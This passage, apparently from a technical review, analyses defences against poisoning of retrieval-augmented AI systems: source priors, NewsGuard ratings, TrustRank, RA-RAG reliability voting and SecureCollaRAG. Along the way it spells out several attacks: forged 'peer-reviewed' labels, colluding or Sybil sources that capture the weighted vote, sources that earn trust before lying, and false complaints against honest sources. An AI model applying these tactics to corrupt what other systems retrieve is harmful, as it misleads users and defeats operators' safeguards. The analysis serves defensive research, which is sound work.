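Suppose an attacker publishes a forged forum post about a drug and words it so closely to the target question that its similarity score is 0.80. The honest documents on the subject, which weren't written to match that question, score only 0.55.

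| Document | Similarity | Prior | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged post, labelled user-generated | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Honest peer-reviewed paper | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Honest blog | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Forged post, mislabelled peer-reviewed | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

The correctly labelled forgery ranks below the paper but still above the blog. If the attacker can get it labelled as peer-reviewed, it ranks above everything else.

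In general, let the forgery have similarity a and prior λ₁, and let an honest document have similarity h and prior λ₂. The forgery ranks higher when a × λ₁ > h × λ₂, which is the same as

a / h > λ₂ / λ₁.

The forgery wins when the ratio of its similarity score to its rival's exceeds the ratio of the rival's prior to its own. The similarity ratio here is 0.80/0.55, or about 1.45. The forgery therefore loses to the paper, where the ratio of priors is 2.38, but beats the blog, where it is 1.25. Once the attacker has forged the label, the ratio of priors against the paper falls to 1, and the forgery beats the paper too.

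Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so a post with a prior of 0.40 can't score above 0.40 however well the attacker words it. Any peer-reviewed paper with a similarity above 0.42 will therefore outrank it, but an honest blog is certain to do so only if its similarity is above 0.80. The rule gives strong protection when highly rated sources answer the question, but little when the only good page is a hobbyist's website.

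The rule can also rank irrelevant pages too high when nobody is attacking. If a patient's blog describes exactly the side effect in the question and has a similarity of 0.60, it scores 0.30. A government page about a different drug needs a similarity of only 0.34 to beat it. A wider gap between the priors makes it easier to rank forgeries lower, but it also ranks reputable pages on the wrong subject higher.

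The effect of the priors also depends on the encoder. If all the plausible candidates have similarities between 0.70 and 0.90, similarity can favour one document over another by a factor of at most 1.29. A peer-reviewed paper's prior is 1.36 times that of an organisation's report, so every such paper would outrank every such report regardless of their content. An operator who changes the encoder may therefore have to reset the priors.

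### Fetching more candidates than the model will read

If a system retrieves only the five most similar documents and then applies the priors, it can reorder those documents but not replace them. To replace any, it has to retrieve more than five. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon retrieve 3k candidates, rerank them and keep the top k, which is 15 candidates when k is 5.

The larger pool helps against an attack like PoisonedRAG, whose five planted texts can fill the top five. A pool of 15 would still contain at least ten other documents. However, an attacker who can plant 15 close matches can fill the larger pool too, leaving no unpoisoned documents for the priors to promote.

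Even with some honest candidates, the rule excludes a forgery only if enough other documents outrank it to fill all five places. If the pool contains two peer-reviewed papers and no other source with a high prior, the other three places go to the highest-ranked remaining documents, which may include the forgery. The model then reads the forgery alongside the papers. The forgery's low prior lowered its rank, but the rule includes no instruction for the model to give it less weight.

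### A test on 120 health documents

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon used a corpus of 110 ordinary documents and 10 adversarial ones. The adversarial documents made false medical claims, were close in meaning to the test questions, and were labelled "user-generated" or "AI-generated". The system returned five documents for each of ten questions, which covered five topics, including vaccine safety and cancer screening.

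*Precision@5*, the share of the five returned documents that are relevant, rose from 0.48 to 0.72. Relevant documents filled 36 of the 50 places, up from 24. The first result was relevant for every question.

The effect on poisoning was much smaller. The share of adversarial documents in the results fell from 0.32 to 0.28, or from 16 of 50 places to 14. It fell on four questions, stayed the same on four and rose on two. Every question still had at least one adversarial document in its top five results.

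The improvement in precision is weak evidence of better security. The study defined relevance by topic, not source, and a prior contains no information about a document's topic. Precision presumably rose because the relevant documents in this small corpus tended to come from highly rated source types. In a corpus with many government pages on unrelated subjects, using the prior could lower precision.

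For the two questions that got worse, the number of adversarial documents rose from one to two. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon suggest that the reranking displaced clean documents with low priors. The inequality above supports this, because a forgery can overtake a document that used to rank above it only if that document has a lower prior. With these priors, a user-generated forgery can overtake an honest document of unknown origin, so the attacker benefits when the operator lacks information about an honest source.

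All of these results also assume correct labels. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon did find that *spoofed* documents, which carried falsely elevated source labels, were harder to suppress than ordinary adversarial ones, but they show this only in a chart and give no rates. They acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the priors could bypass the penalty entirely by forging a label.

They ran no significance tests because there were only ten questions, and they call the results exploratory. A net change of two documents out of 50 could easily be chance. They also tried narrower and wider sets of priors on four of the questions. When the gap between the highest and lowest prior was 0.25, Precision@5 rose only from 0.50 to 0.55, but with gaps of 0.65 and 0.89 it reached 0.80. They don't report how these changes affected the adversarial documents, so it's unclear whether harsher priors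 would have kept more of them out.

One optional addition could make things worse. It raises each document's prior according to the priors of its three nearest neighbours in the index:

λ′(d) = λ(d) + 0.10 × Σ sim(d, n) × λ(n),

with a maximum of 1. An attacker can exploit this by writing a forgery that resembles good papers. If a user-generated post has three peer-reviewed neighbours, each at a similarity of 0.80, its prior rises from 0.40 to 0.63. The papers can rise only from 0.95 to 1, so the advantage the forgery needs falls from 2.38 to 1.59. In the experiment, the addition had a marginal effect and did as well as or better than the plain rule on most questions, but the forgeries weren't written to take advantage of it.

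### Setting priors by hand or buying ratings

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon chose their priors by judgement and don't claim that the values are optimal. Eight priors are enough for any corpus, because a document that fits no other type counts as "unknown", but a teaching hospital's blog gets the same prior as a blog selling miracle cures. Someone also has to assign each document a type. This should be based on a verified signature or the domain that served the page, since an attacker can write "peer-reviewed" in any field that uploaders fill in.

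Professional ratings distinguish between individual sites. NewsGuard, which sells such ratings, employs journalists to assess news and information sites against nine criteria. According to NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, each criterion is pass or fail and has a fixed number of points.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish significant amounts of false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
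| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Identifies who is in charge | 5 |
| Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

An analyst examines the site, drafts the assessment, and asks the publisher for comment if the site seems likely to fail any criterion. At least one senior editor and both chief executives then review the draft. Scores of 75 to 99 mean "generally credible", scores of 60 to 74 mean "credible with exceptions", and sites scoring below 60 count as unreliable.

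Dividing a site's NewsGuard score by 100 doesn't give a sound prior, because the score doesn't estimate how often the site is right. A site that failed only the first criterion, on false content, would still score 78, and one that also failed the second would score 60. Such a site would probably fail other criteria too, but these scores show how far good disclosure can offset bad content. An operator worried about poisoning could use the result for the first criterion separately, since NewsGuard gives customers the individual results as well as the total.

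The ratings also apply to whole sites. Microsoft, which offers them in its classroom tools, warns teachers that a newspaper with a perfect score still publishes opinion pieces. NewsGuard doesn't score platforms that mainly host users' posts with little vetting. These platforms are among the easiest places for an attacker to plant a document, so the operator needs another prior for them.

According to NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* page, its ratings cover more than 35,000 sources, which account for over 95% of online engagement with news. That would cover most popular news stories, but a RAG system also retrieves manuals, local association pages and specialist blogs. Researchers often use a smaller set of ratings for 11,520 news domains. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) explains that Lin and colleagues built this set by combining six rating databases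 through principal component analysis, which here extracts the score that best captures what the six have in common. The scores run from 0 to 1.

The monthly web maps in *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contain between 45 and 51 million domains, even without those that have very few links. The 11,520 rated domains amount to about one in 4,000. For the rest, an operator needs a default or an automatic estimate.

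### Authority from links

Search engines faced the same problem two decades ago and estimated a page's standing from the links that point to it. The best-known method is *PageRank*, which treats a page as important if other important pages link to it. Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, give the formula as

r(p) = α × Σ r(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α)/N.

The sum covers every page q that links to page p, and each q divides its score equally among the ω(q) pages it links to. N is the number of pages on the web, and α is usually 0.85. The second term gives every page the same small amount. A computer begins with equal scores and repeats the calculation until the scores settle.

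PageRank is easy to exploit because it gives every page a small starting score. A spammer can create thousands of pages and link them all to one target to raise its score.

*TrustRank* changes only that term. Human reviewers first choose a *seed set* of sites they trust, and the formula becomes

t(p) = α × Σ t(q)/ω(q) + (1 − α) × d(p),

where d(p) is 1 divided by the number of seeds if p is a seed, and 0 otherwise. All trust now starts at the seeds and spreads outwards along links, becoming weaker at each step. A thousand spam pages that link to one another have no trust to share unless a trusted page links to one of them. The method relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones.

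Gyöngyi and colleagues applied TrustRank to 31 million sites indexed by the search engine AltaVista. To find seed sites from which trust would spread widely, they ran PageRank with every link reversed, which favours sites that lead to many others. They took the top 25,000, discarded those missing from the main web directories, examined 1,250 of the remainder by hand and kept 178. They accepted only sites controlled by a clearly identifiable authority, such as a university, government body or company, because these were less likely to deteriorate.

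They then sorted the sites by score into 20 groups and checked a sample from each. Almost 20% of the usable sample in PageRank's second-highest group was spam, while TrustRank's top five groups had virtually none. One of the paper's three authors made all the spam judgements, which could have biased them, but the difference is large.

Trust scores based on links can misjudge both good and bad pages. In the paper's seven-page example, one good page scores zero because nobody links to it. A bad page scores 0.13, higher than another good page's score, because a good page links to it by mistake. On the real web, over 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links and therefore no trust. Attackers can obtain links by posting on unmoderated message boards of respectable sites, or by building a "honey pot", a useful resource that attracts honest links and passes the trust on to hidden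 spam.

TrustRank was designed to find spam rather than false information, and a popular site that publishes bad medical advice can have many honest links from trusted sites. To test how well links indicate credibility, Kondrup and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the 0-to-1 professional ratings from links alone. Its average error was 0.128, compared with 0.167 for guessing the same value every time. Its largest error was 0.763, enough to make an unreliable site look reputable or the reverse. A model that also used the sites' text over several months reduced the average error to 0.107, but attackers control the text of their own sites.

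The different sources of priors compare as follows.

| Method | Coverage | Cost | Ways to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set source types | Any document, with a default for unknown sources | A few numbers, plus a label for every document | Forge the label or publish under a better type |
| Professional ratings | Thousands of sites, mostly news | Repeated reviews by trained staff | Plant text on a well-rated site |
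| PageRank | Every site in the crawl | A calculation over the whole web graph | Create many pages that link to the target |
| TrustRank | Sites that links connect to the seeds | The same calculation, plus manual checks of possible seeds | Obtain links from trusted sites |

Another way to fill the gaps is to ask a language model how credible a domain is. Kondrup and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini, given only the domain's name, had an average error of 0.162, barely better than guessing the same score for every domain. It gave no rating for about 20% of the domains. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) examines recently created sites that are unfamiliar to the model. In its examples, Llama 3.3 rated one site low because it lacked information about the site, and rated others based on what their names suggested. An attacker can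 register a domain name of their choice for a few dollars, so a rating based on the name is hardly an external anchor. It would be safer to use the model's ratings only for sites with an established record.

### Domain ratings in RAG systems

Some studies use professional ratings only to evaluate a system's sources. For example, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) uses NewsGuard scores to assess the sites that models cite when they search the web. This can reveal that a model cites unreliable sites, but it doesn't test whether reranking would fix the problem.

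*From Questions to Trust Reports* (Alwasiak, Ateia and colleagues, 2026) uses source ratings during retrieval. Its system writes reports to help readers judge whether a news article is trustworthy, and was entered in a 2025 competition run by TREC, a series of evaluations of search technology. After ranking documents by relevance, the system looked up each document's domain in the set of 11,520 rated domains. One filter kept the three most relevant documents with a trust score of at least 0.7.

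A domain missing from the list received a score of 0, so this filter treated an obscure but careful local newspaper like the worst propaganda site. It therefore works much like a list of approved sources, which is reasonable if a planted document would do serious harm and the approved sources cover the subject. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes the general trade-off between a curated collection, whose sources a service can trust but which can't answer every question, and the open web, which has material of uneven quality on almost anything.

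The competition results don't show whether the trust filter helped, because Alwasiak and colleagues submitted only one run, with the filter on. Human assessors generally gave the reports low scores for how well they supported the expected answers. The competition also didn't include planted documents. Alwasiak and colleagues found that reranking by relevance alone raised the average trust score of the results, which suggests that relevance and reputation overlap somewhat when there is no attack.

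*ReliableRAG* (2026) includes an attack that plants three documents per question, all supporting the same wrong answer. In the paper's ideal setting, every Wikipedia document gets a credibility score of 10 and every planted document gets 1. The paper presents this as an upper bound, since a real system wouldn't know which documents had been planted. In the other setting, a language model assigns the scores.

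Some systems give reputation a smaller role. Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, split the retrieved documents into individual claims and score each claim c as

s(c) = log(1 + n) + α × trust + β × similarity,

where n is the number of supporting claims from other documents, trust is a rating of the claim's domain, and α and β are fixed weights. Because the terms are added, a low rating is a fixed handicap that other evidence can overcome, whereas in the multiplicative rule it limits the highest score a document can get. Eletter and colleagues deliberately keep the trust term weak, so that a single reputable source can't override broad disagreement among the others. This helps an honest blog whose claims other documents support, but it would also help several planted documents that support one another.

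With half of the retrieved passages corrupted, MIRAGE raised GPT-5-mini's average factuality score from 54 to 81 out of 100, close to the 83 the model scored with clean passages and no defence. However, most of the system works by comparing claims with one another and looking for contradictions. The main tests of individual components removed parts of this process but kept the domain ratings, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from reputation.

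## Estimating reliability from agreement between sources

Hand-set priors and professional ratings both require someone to judge a source in advance, and nobody has done this for most of the web. A RAG system can instead estimate a source's reliability from how often its answers match those of other sources. This requires no human fact-checkers and covers any source that answers enough of the same questions as the others. The method fails when sources agree for some reason other than being right.

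### Truth discovery

Source reliability and the correct answers have to be estimated together, because each is needed to estimate the other. Methods for *truth discovery* start by giving every source the same weight and treating the answer with the most votes as provisionally true. Sources that often match these answers gain weight, and the others lose it. A second vote with the new weights may change some answers, so the method updates the weights again and repeats both steps until the weights settle.

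The same procedure is useful in crowdsourcing, where a company pays many people to label images or sort comments. It can pick out careless workers even though nobody knows the correct labels, because someone who clicks at random rarely agrees with the majority.

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), a paper by researchers at Google, applied the idea to the web. Software extracted simple claims from pages, such as a person's nationality, and a statistical model estimated which were true and how accurate each site was. Unlike PageRank, this could rate an obscure but accurate site above a popular gossip site. The model also had to separate a site's mistakes from those of the extraction software, which could misread a correct page. RAG has the same problem because the language model can also misread a correct page.

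### How RA-RAG sets its weights

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2024) adapts a crowdsourcing algorithm to RAG. Its system, RA-RAG (Reliability-Aware RAG), first divides the corpus by source. A source may be a news site, a social media account or a single politician, depending on the application.

Before answering users, the system works through fact-checking questions generated from the documents. For example, a document that blames COVID-19 on 5G networks leads to the question "What causes COVID-19?" The system then does the following:

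1. The retriever searches each source separately, and the language model writes an answer from that source's documents alone or replies "I don't know".
2. A program called AlignScore rates how well the documents support the answer. If the score is below 0.1, the system replaces the answer with "I don't know".
3. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one text implies another, groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other.
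4. The system adds up the weights of the sources behind each group, and the group with the largest total becomes the consensus. This is *weighted majority voting*. Every source has a weight of 1 in the first round.
5. For each source, the system computes w, the share of its answers that match the consensus, ignoring any "I don't know". With N sources, the source's new weight is v = Nw − 1.

Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the weights stop changing or the system reaches a set number of rounds.

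In the formula, N is the largest number of different answers the sources could give. A source that guessed at random among N answers would be right 1/N of the time and get a weight of zero. A source that does worse gets a negative weight, so its support for an answer counts against that answer.

Voting by source already blunts an attack like PoisonedRAG, because five planted texts on one website produce only one answer and one vote.

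The filter in step 2 deals with reading errors. When the retrieved documents don't help, a language model often answers from its training instead, and the source then gets credit for that answer. Hwang and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. When the retrieved documents were irrelevant, the model gave the correct answer 26% of the time without the filter and 4% with it. The share of "I don't know" replies rose from 51% to 91% with the filter.

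They also simulated four unreliable sources that rarely had a relevant document and one reliable source that often did. Without the filter, the unreliable sources gained too much weight, and accuracy was 49.0%, compared with 53.7% with the filter. But the filter checks an answer against the source's own documents, so a false answer taken faithfully from a false document usually passes.

When a user asks a question, the system goes through the sources from most to least reliable and stops when it has a fixed number of answers other than "I don't know" (four in most of the experiments). Those sources then vote with their final weights.

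### Five sources, and three that collude

Suppose a corpus has five sources. Three are honest and always right, and the other two are malicious and always give the same false answer. In the first round, the correct answer wins every fact-checking question by three votes to two. The honest sources match the consensus every time, so w = 1 and their weight becomes 5 × 1 − 1 = 4. The malicious sources never match it, so w = 0 and their weight becomes −1.

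Later, a user asks a question that only one honest source and both liars have documents about. A simple majority vote would choose the lie by two to one. The weighted vote scores the honest answer 4 and the lie −2, so it chooses the honest answer.

Now suppose that three of the five sources collude on the same lies and only two are honest. In the first round, the lie gets a three-to-two majority on every question. The algorithm gives each colluder a weight of 4 and each honest source a weight of −1, and further rounds change nothing. If a later question reaches both honest sources and only one colluder, a simple majority would choose the truth by two to one, but the weighted vote chooses the lie by 4 to −2 because its weights were learned from a corrupted consensus.

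A better formula wouldn't solve this, because the algorithm's only input is which sources agree. Three honest sources and two liars produce the same pattern of agreement as three colluders and two honest sources. To tell these cases apart, the operator needs outside information, such as already verified answers to some of the questions.

### Simulated sources

Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG on sources they simulated using questions from NQ, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. For every question, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased genuine passages, generated nine wrong answers and wrote three documents supporting each wrong answer. Each simulated source had a relevant document for about 60% of the questions. They used 200 questions from each set to estimate reliability and 1,400 to measure accuracy.

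The harshest test used nine sources, each either a "hammer", right 90% of the time, or an "adversary", right 10% of the time. The table below gives percentage accuracy on NQ with Llama 3 8B. The last column is for a weighted vote that uses the sources' true reliabilities.

| Adversaries among nine sources | Standard RAG | RobustRAG | Simple majority | RA-RAG | True reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
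| 1 | 61.2 | 67.6 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 74.5 |
| 3 | 50.3 | 54.0 | 68.6 | 71.7 | 71.9 |
| 5 | 40.9 | 36.8 | 55.7 | 67.2 | 67.0 |
| 7 | 29.4 | 20.1 | 32.7 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

RA-RAG did no better than a simple majority vote with one adversary, but with seven it was 23 percentage points ahead and matched the vote that used the true reliabilities. On TriviaQA with seven adversaries, RA-RAG scored 72.2% and the simple majority vote scored 47.7%. The model scored 62.1% without any documents, so the simple majority vote was worse than not retrieving anything.

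For example, one question in a six-source test asked when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* would return. One source gave the correct date, November 2017, two gave November 2018, and three gave no answer. RA-RAG had estimated the first source's reliability at 0.89 and that of the two sources that gave November 2018 at 0.26 and 0.32. The formula converts these estimates to weights of 4.34, 0.56 and 0.92, so the correct date wins by 4.34 to 1.48.

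In this simulation, the algorithm can find two honest sources among nine because the lying majority doesn't coordinate. Whenever a simulated source lies, it picks one of the nine wrong answers at random. With seven adversaries, these settings imply about 3.9 false answers to an average question, or roughly 0.4 votes for each wrong answer, while the correct answer gets about 1.5. If the seven adversaries had all chosen the same lie, it would have had about 3.8 votes and won easily. A real attacker would lose nothing by coordinating, since the purpose of poisoning is to promote one particular answer.

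Colluders may not need a majority. Suppose four of the nine sources collude, and each has a document for every fact-checking question. The other five are always right, but each has a document for only 60% of the questions, so three honest sources answer on average. In the first round, the colluders win outright on 66% of the questions and tie on another 26%. Even if every tie goes to the honest sources, the update gives each colluder a weight of about 5.0 and each honest source about 3.3. In the second round, the four colluders outweigh all five honest sources combined by 19.9 to 16.4, so their false answer wins on every question. The attacker can also influence which questions the system asks, because the system generates them from documents in the corpus.

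These experiments used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Phi-3-mini and GPT-4o-mini, all of which are now old. A current model would probably misread fewer documents, which would make the filter less important. But better models wouldn't remove the vote's vulnerability to collusion, because the arithmetic of the vote doesn't depend on the model.

### The cost of asking every source

Answering from every source separately takes more computation as the number of sources grows. Hwang and colleagues measured how much computation RA-RAG saves by stopping after four usable answers. With 1,000 sources and GPT-4o-mini, the average question on NQ took 5,415 tokens (the word fragments that models process) instead of 627,115, and about nine calls to the model instead of 1,000. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 76.8%. With ten sources, the saving was about a third.

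The system has to select sources for relevance as well as reliability. When it used only the four most reliable of the 1,000 sources, accuracy was 68.9%, because those four often had nothing on the subject.

These savings apply to users' questions but not to the earlier estimation, in which every source has to answer every fact-checking question. With 1,000 sources and 200 questions, that takes 200,000 model calls. At the paper's prices, these would cost only about $19, but the operator has to pay again whenever it updates the weights.

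Selecting only four sources for each answer also means that an attacker who controls three highly rated sources on a subject can usually decide the answer, however many lower-rated sources disagree.

### Real speakers

Hwang and colleagues also estimated the reliability of three real speakers: two politicians and an X account that posts breaking news. The politicians' claims and the verdicts on them came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, while the researchers checked the X account's posts by hand. The system turned each claim into a yes-or-no question, retrieved 20 results from Google News and had GPT-4o-mini answer it.

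| Speaker | Claims | Estimated reliability | Actual share true | Verdicts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.175 | 0.165 | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.539 | 0.606 | 93.2% |
| Account on X | 244 | 0.660 | 0.738 | 79.5% |

The estimates rank the speakers correctly and are off by at most 0.08. This is encouraging, but the test was easy in some respects. PolitiFact chooses claims that seem to need checking, and the press has usually covered them already. The search may even have found articles reporting PolitiFact's own verdicts. The account on X posted about recent events that fewer outlets had covered, and the system was less accurate in classifying its posts. Specialised topics, which have few sources to compare, remain difficult, according to the paper.

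Nobody was trying to corrupt the Google News results either. The test shows that honest news coverage can be used to estimate how often a speaker is wrong. Finding the honest sources in a corpus partly written by an attacker is a different task.

### Reputation from feedback

Some systems learn from *feedback* instead of agreement. Somebody checks a sample of each source's documents, and the system updates the source's record with the result. A common way to turn such a record into a number is the Beta reputation rule, which Jøsang and Ismail proposed in 2002. If a source has been right r times and wrong s times, its estimated reliability is

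(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

A source with no record gets a score of 0.5. A source that was right 9 times out of 10 gets 0.83, and one that was right 90 times out of 100 gets 0.89, because a longer record justifies more confidence. The name comes from the Beta distribution, which describes how uncertain the estimate is.

Kumar and Sahaym use a version of this rule to adjust how strictly their filter treats each source. For every source they keep two running totals, a for checked documents that turned out to be poisoned and b for those that turned out to be honest. The fraction π = a/(a + b) estimates the chance that a document from that source is poisoned. They compare its odds with π₀, the chance for a source with no record:

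κ = [π / (1 − π)] / [π₀ / (1 − π₀)].

A new source has κ = 1. A good record can lower κ to as little as 0.25, and a bad one can raise it to as much as 20. The filter blocks a document if its suspicion score reaches 1/(1 + ρκ), where ρ is how many times worse it is to admit a poisoned document than to block a clean one.

If ρ is 10, a newcomer's documents are blocked at a score of 0.09. The threshold is 0.29 for a source with the best possible record and 0.005 for one with the worst. A document with a score of 0.20 would therefore be accepted from a source with the best possible record but not from a newcomer. Because κ has a lower limit, a document that looks very suspicious is blocked even if its source has a perfect record.

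On the medical texts padded with shuffled words, this rule cut the filter's miss rate from 32.1% to 1.4% at a threshold that allows 5% false positives. Kumar and Sahaym don't count this as evidence of detection, because poisoned and honest documents never shared a source, so the source labels identified the poison perfectly. They assigned the sources themselves, since most of the attacks they reproduced don't specify who publishes the poison.

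They report this as a "provenance leakage" of 1.000, which is the AUROC of a detector that looks only at the source's name. Once the system had a few checked documents from each source, it could use the name alone to tell whether the rest were poisoned. A real attacker may edit Wikipedia or hack a respected site, and that source would then supply both poisoned and clean documents.

The feedback also has to come from outside the filter. Kumar and Sahaym used the filter's own decisions to update sources' records in an earlier version of their system, whose results they have withdrawn. In such a design, a poisoned document that the filter misses improves its source's reputation, so the filter is more likely to miss the next one from that source.

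### Comparing documents in a graph

*Combating Knowledge Corruption in Agent Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCollaRAG, which combines agreement between sources with a trained classifier. The system is meant for organisations, such as hospitals, that each hold their own documents. It sends the question to every source, and each returns its five most relevant documents. The system then builds a graph of these documents, linking those with similar meanings and categories.

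A graph neural network, a model that learns from the connections as well as the points, gives each document a credibility score between 0 and 1. If the score is uncertain, a language model checks the document for violations of common sense, and the network scores it again. The system discards documents with low scores and updates each source's reliability:

new reliability = β × old reliability + (1 − β) × average credibility of its latest documents.

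A β close to 1 makes the reliability change slowly.

Wang and colleagues tested three attacks, each with fewer than half of the sources malicious. The first adds fixed false content, the second is PoisonedRAG, and the third, which they designed to be harder to spot, makes varied changes to genuine documents. The next table gives the results for the second and third attacks with the language model DeepSeek-V3. FilterRAG is a defence that removes documents with an unusual density of keywords.

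| Defence | PoisonedRAG, medical notes | Altered documents, medical notes | PoisonedRAG, NQ | Altered documents, NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several sources, no filter | 78.8% | 32.1% | 72.9% | 65.0% |
| RobustRAG | 80.1% | 38.4% | 44.5% | 51.5% |
| FilterRAG | 8.5% | 18.2% | 18.0% | 42.4% |
| SecureCollaRAG | 5.2% | 5.7% | 16.1% | 27.1% |

Wang and colleagues calculate these attack success rates by subtracting the average score for correct answers from 100%, so ordinary mistakes count as successful attacks. SecureCollaRAG has the lowest rate in every column shown here, but not in every test. With Qwen-2.5-14B on the medical notes, PoisonedRAG's rate was 23.8% against SecureCollaRAG and 14.3% against FilterRAG.

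It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from comparing sources. The network also uses a document's length, keywords and emotional tone, which the attacker controls. Its training data included documents altered by the same attack that appears in the table, whereas an operator may face an attack that its classifier was not trained on. The common-sense check adds the language model's own knowledge, and the classifier made more errors in every test without it.

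When reliability is learned from the filter's own verdicts, the filter's mistakes can raise the scores of malicious sources. Malicious sources that used PoisonedRAG on the medical notes ended with an average reliability of 0.018. Those that altered genuine documents ended with 0.287, because the network classified more of their documents as credible. Honest sources still scored much higher, at 0.818.

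The paper describes the system as "Byzantine-tolerant", a term from distributed computing for systems that keep working when some components behave arbitrarily. Arbitrary behaviour usually includes conspiring, but Wang and colleagues assume that the attackers act independently. Their proof that the risk of misjudging a document stays small also assumes that the network can separate malicious documents from honest ones by a clear margin. They base this on a plot of PoisonedRAG's documents, but the two groups overlap in their plot of the altered documents.

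### Copied content

Agreement is good evidence only if the sources reached their answers independently. If a news agency makes a mistake and 20 newspapers reprint the story, a voting system counts 21 votes for one error. RA-RAG's formula then gives the newspapers higher reliability scores for agreeing and a lower score to a reporter who checked the facts.

Shared mistakes can be better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Suppose two independent sources are each right on 80% of questions, and their errors are spread evenly over nine wrong answers. Both will be right on 64% of questions, so frequent agreement on correct answers is weak evidence of copying. They will give the same wrong answer on only 0.2 × 0.2 / 9, or about 0.4%, of questions. If two sources with this accuracy share a wrong answer on 5% of questions, one is probably copying the other or both are using the same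 faulty source, and the system could count them as a single vote.

This test requires the system to know which answers are wrong. If the copies already outvote the other sources, the system will treat their shared error as the truth. Attackers can also avoid detection by giving ordinary, independent answers to every question except the one they care about, because a single shared error looks like a coincidence.

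### Many identities under one owner

An attacker who registers ten websites gets ten votes if the system counts each website as a separate source. Security researchers call this a *Sybil attack*. The websites can build good records with little effort by republishing accurate articles from elsewhere, because the voting formula doesn't distinguish copied facts from original work.

None of these systems solves the problem. Kumar and Sahaym leave it to the outside provider that verifies identities, and they ran no test with several identities under one owner. RA-RAG gives every source, including new ones, an equal vote in the first round. The SecureCollaRAG paper gives the starting reliability of new sources as 0.5 in one place and 1 in another. If it is 1, an attacker could escape a bad record by opening a new account.

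An operator can limit the damage by defining sources more broadly, for example by giving one vote to all the sites with the same owner. This requires reliable ownership records. Broad definitions are also risky for large platforms with many authors. If all of Wikipedia counts as one source and the three passages retrieved from it are planted, the false answer gets Wikipedia's large weight.

A system can also give new sources no vote until they have a track record. This delays an attacker but also excludes honest newcomers, which may be the only sources on a new subject.

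### Sources that earn trust and then lie

A reliability score describes a source's past behaviour, so an attacker can earn a good score and exploit it later, or hack a source that is already trusted. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge this risk in RA-RAG, whose weights stay the same until the operator estimates them again.

A poisoning attack may need only one false answer to succeed. Suppose a source answers 199 of 200 fact-checking questions correctly and gives a false answer to the other. Its estimated reliability is 0.995, which gives it a weight of 7.96 out of 8 when there are nine sources. If the question the attacker targets isn't among the fact-checking questions, the source gets the full 8. The score is accurate, since the source is right almost every time, but it doesn't help with the question under attack.

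Feedback can catch a source that repeatedly publishes poisoned documents, and Kumar and Sahaym calculated how many it takes. Their rule gradually discounts old evidence, and it discounts good behaviour faster than bad. The base rate π₀ in their setup was 0.343, so about a third of documents from unknown sources were poisoned. A source with the best possible record could publish 18 poisoned documents in a row, all caught by a checker, and still rank above a newcomer. It lost that advantage on the 19th. With a base rate of 0.05, it lost the advantage on the third, because newcomers started out more trusted.

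Only checked documents count towards these totals. If checkers looked at one document in ten, a source would publish about 190 poisoned documents before reaching 19 adverse findings.

A source can also mix lies with honest documents indefinitely. At the higher base rate, 34.3%, it stays ahead of a newcomer as long as less than 11.5% of its checked documents are poisoned. At the lower base rate, 5%, the limit is 1.3%. If good and bad evidence decayed at the same speed, these limits would equal the base rates, so the uneven decay greatly reduces the share of poisoned documents a source can include without falling behind a newcomer.

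When checkers wrongly condemn a document, its honest source loses as much standing as a source that planted a poisoned one. The system can't distinguish a source that poisons 2% of its documents from an honest one that checkers wrongly condemn 2% of the time. At the lower base rate, both end up with a worse standing than a newcomer. An attacker who can file false complaints could therefore push an honest competitor below a newly created account without planting any documents.

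## Combining search rank with contradiction checks

An operator with no reputation records can still use search rank to judge documents. Web search engines rank pages partly by their standing, through methods such as PageRank, and have spent more than two decades countering attempts to manipulate their rankings. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats a document's position in the results as evidence of its reliability. Someone who wants an AI-written summary to name their car as the best-selling sedan must first get a page into the top results, and Shen and colleagues argue that first place is harder to reach than tenth.

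Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, had rejected this assumption. They consider rankings and timestamps too easy to manipulate, so their defence, RobustRAG, treats all retrieved passages alike. The two papers share three authors, and the later one uses RobustRAG as its main comparison.

Rank is an external trust anchor only if it reflects more than the text, which a ranking by embedding similarity doesn't.

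### Voting on isolated answers

RobustRAG has the language model answer from each passage separately, so a forged passage can't influence the answers drawn from the others. It then counts how many answers contain each keyword, drops the rare keywords, and has the model answer the question again using only the keywords that remain. For short answers, a keyword must appear in at least min(0.2n, 3) answers, where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". With ten such answers, a keyword must appear in at least two, so a false keyword that appears only in the answer from one forged passage is dropped. With five, one appearance is enough, and the false keyword is kept.

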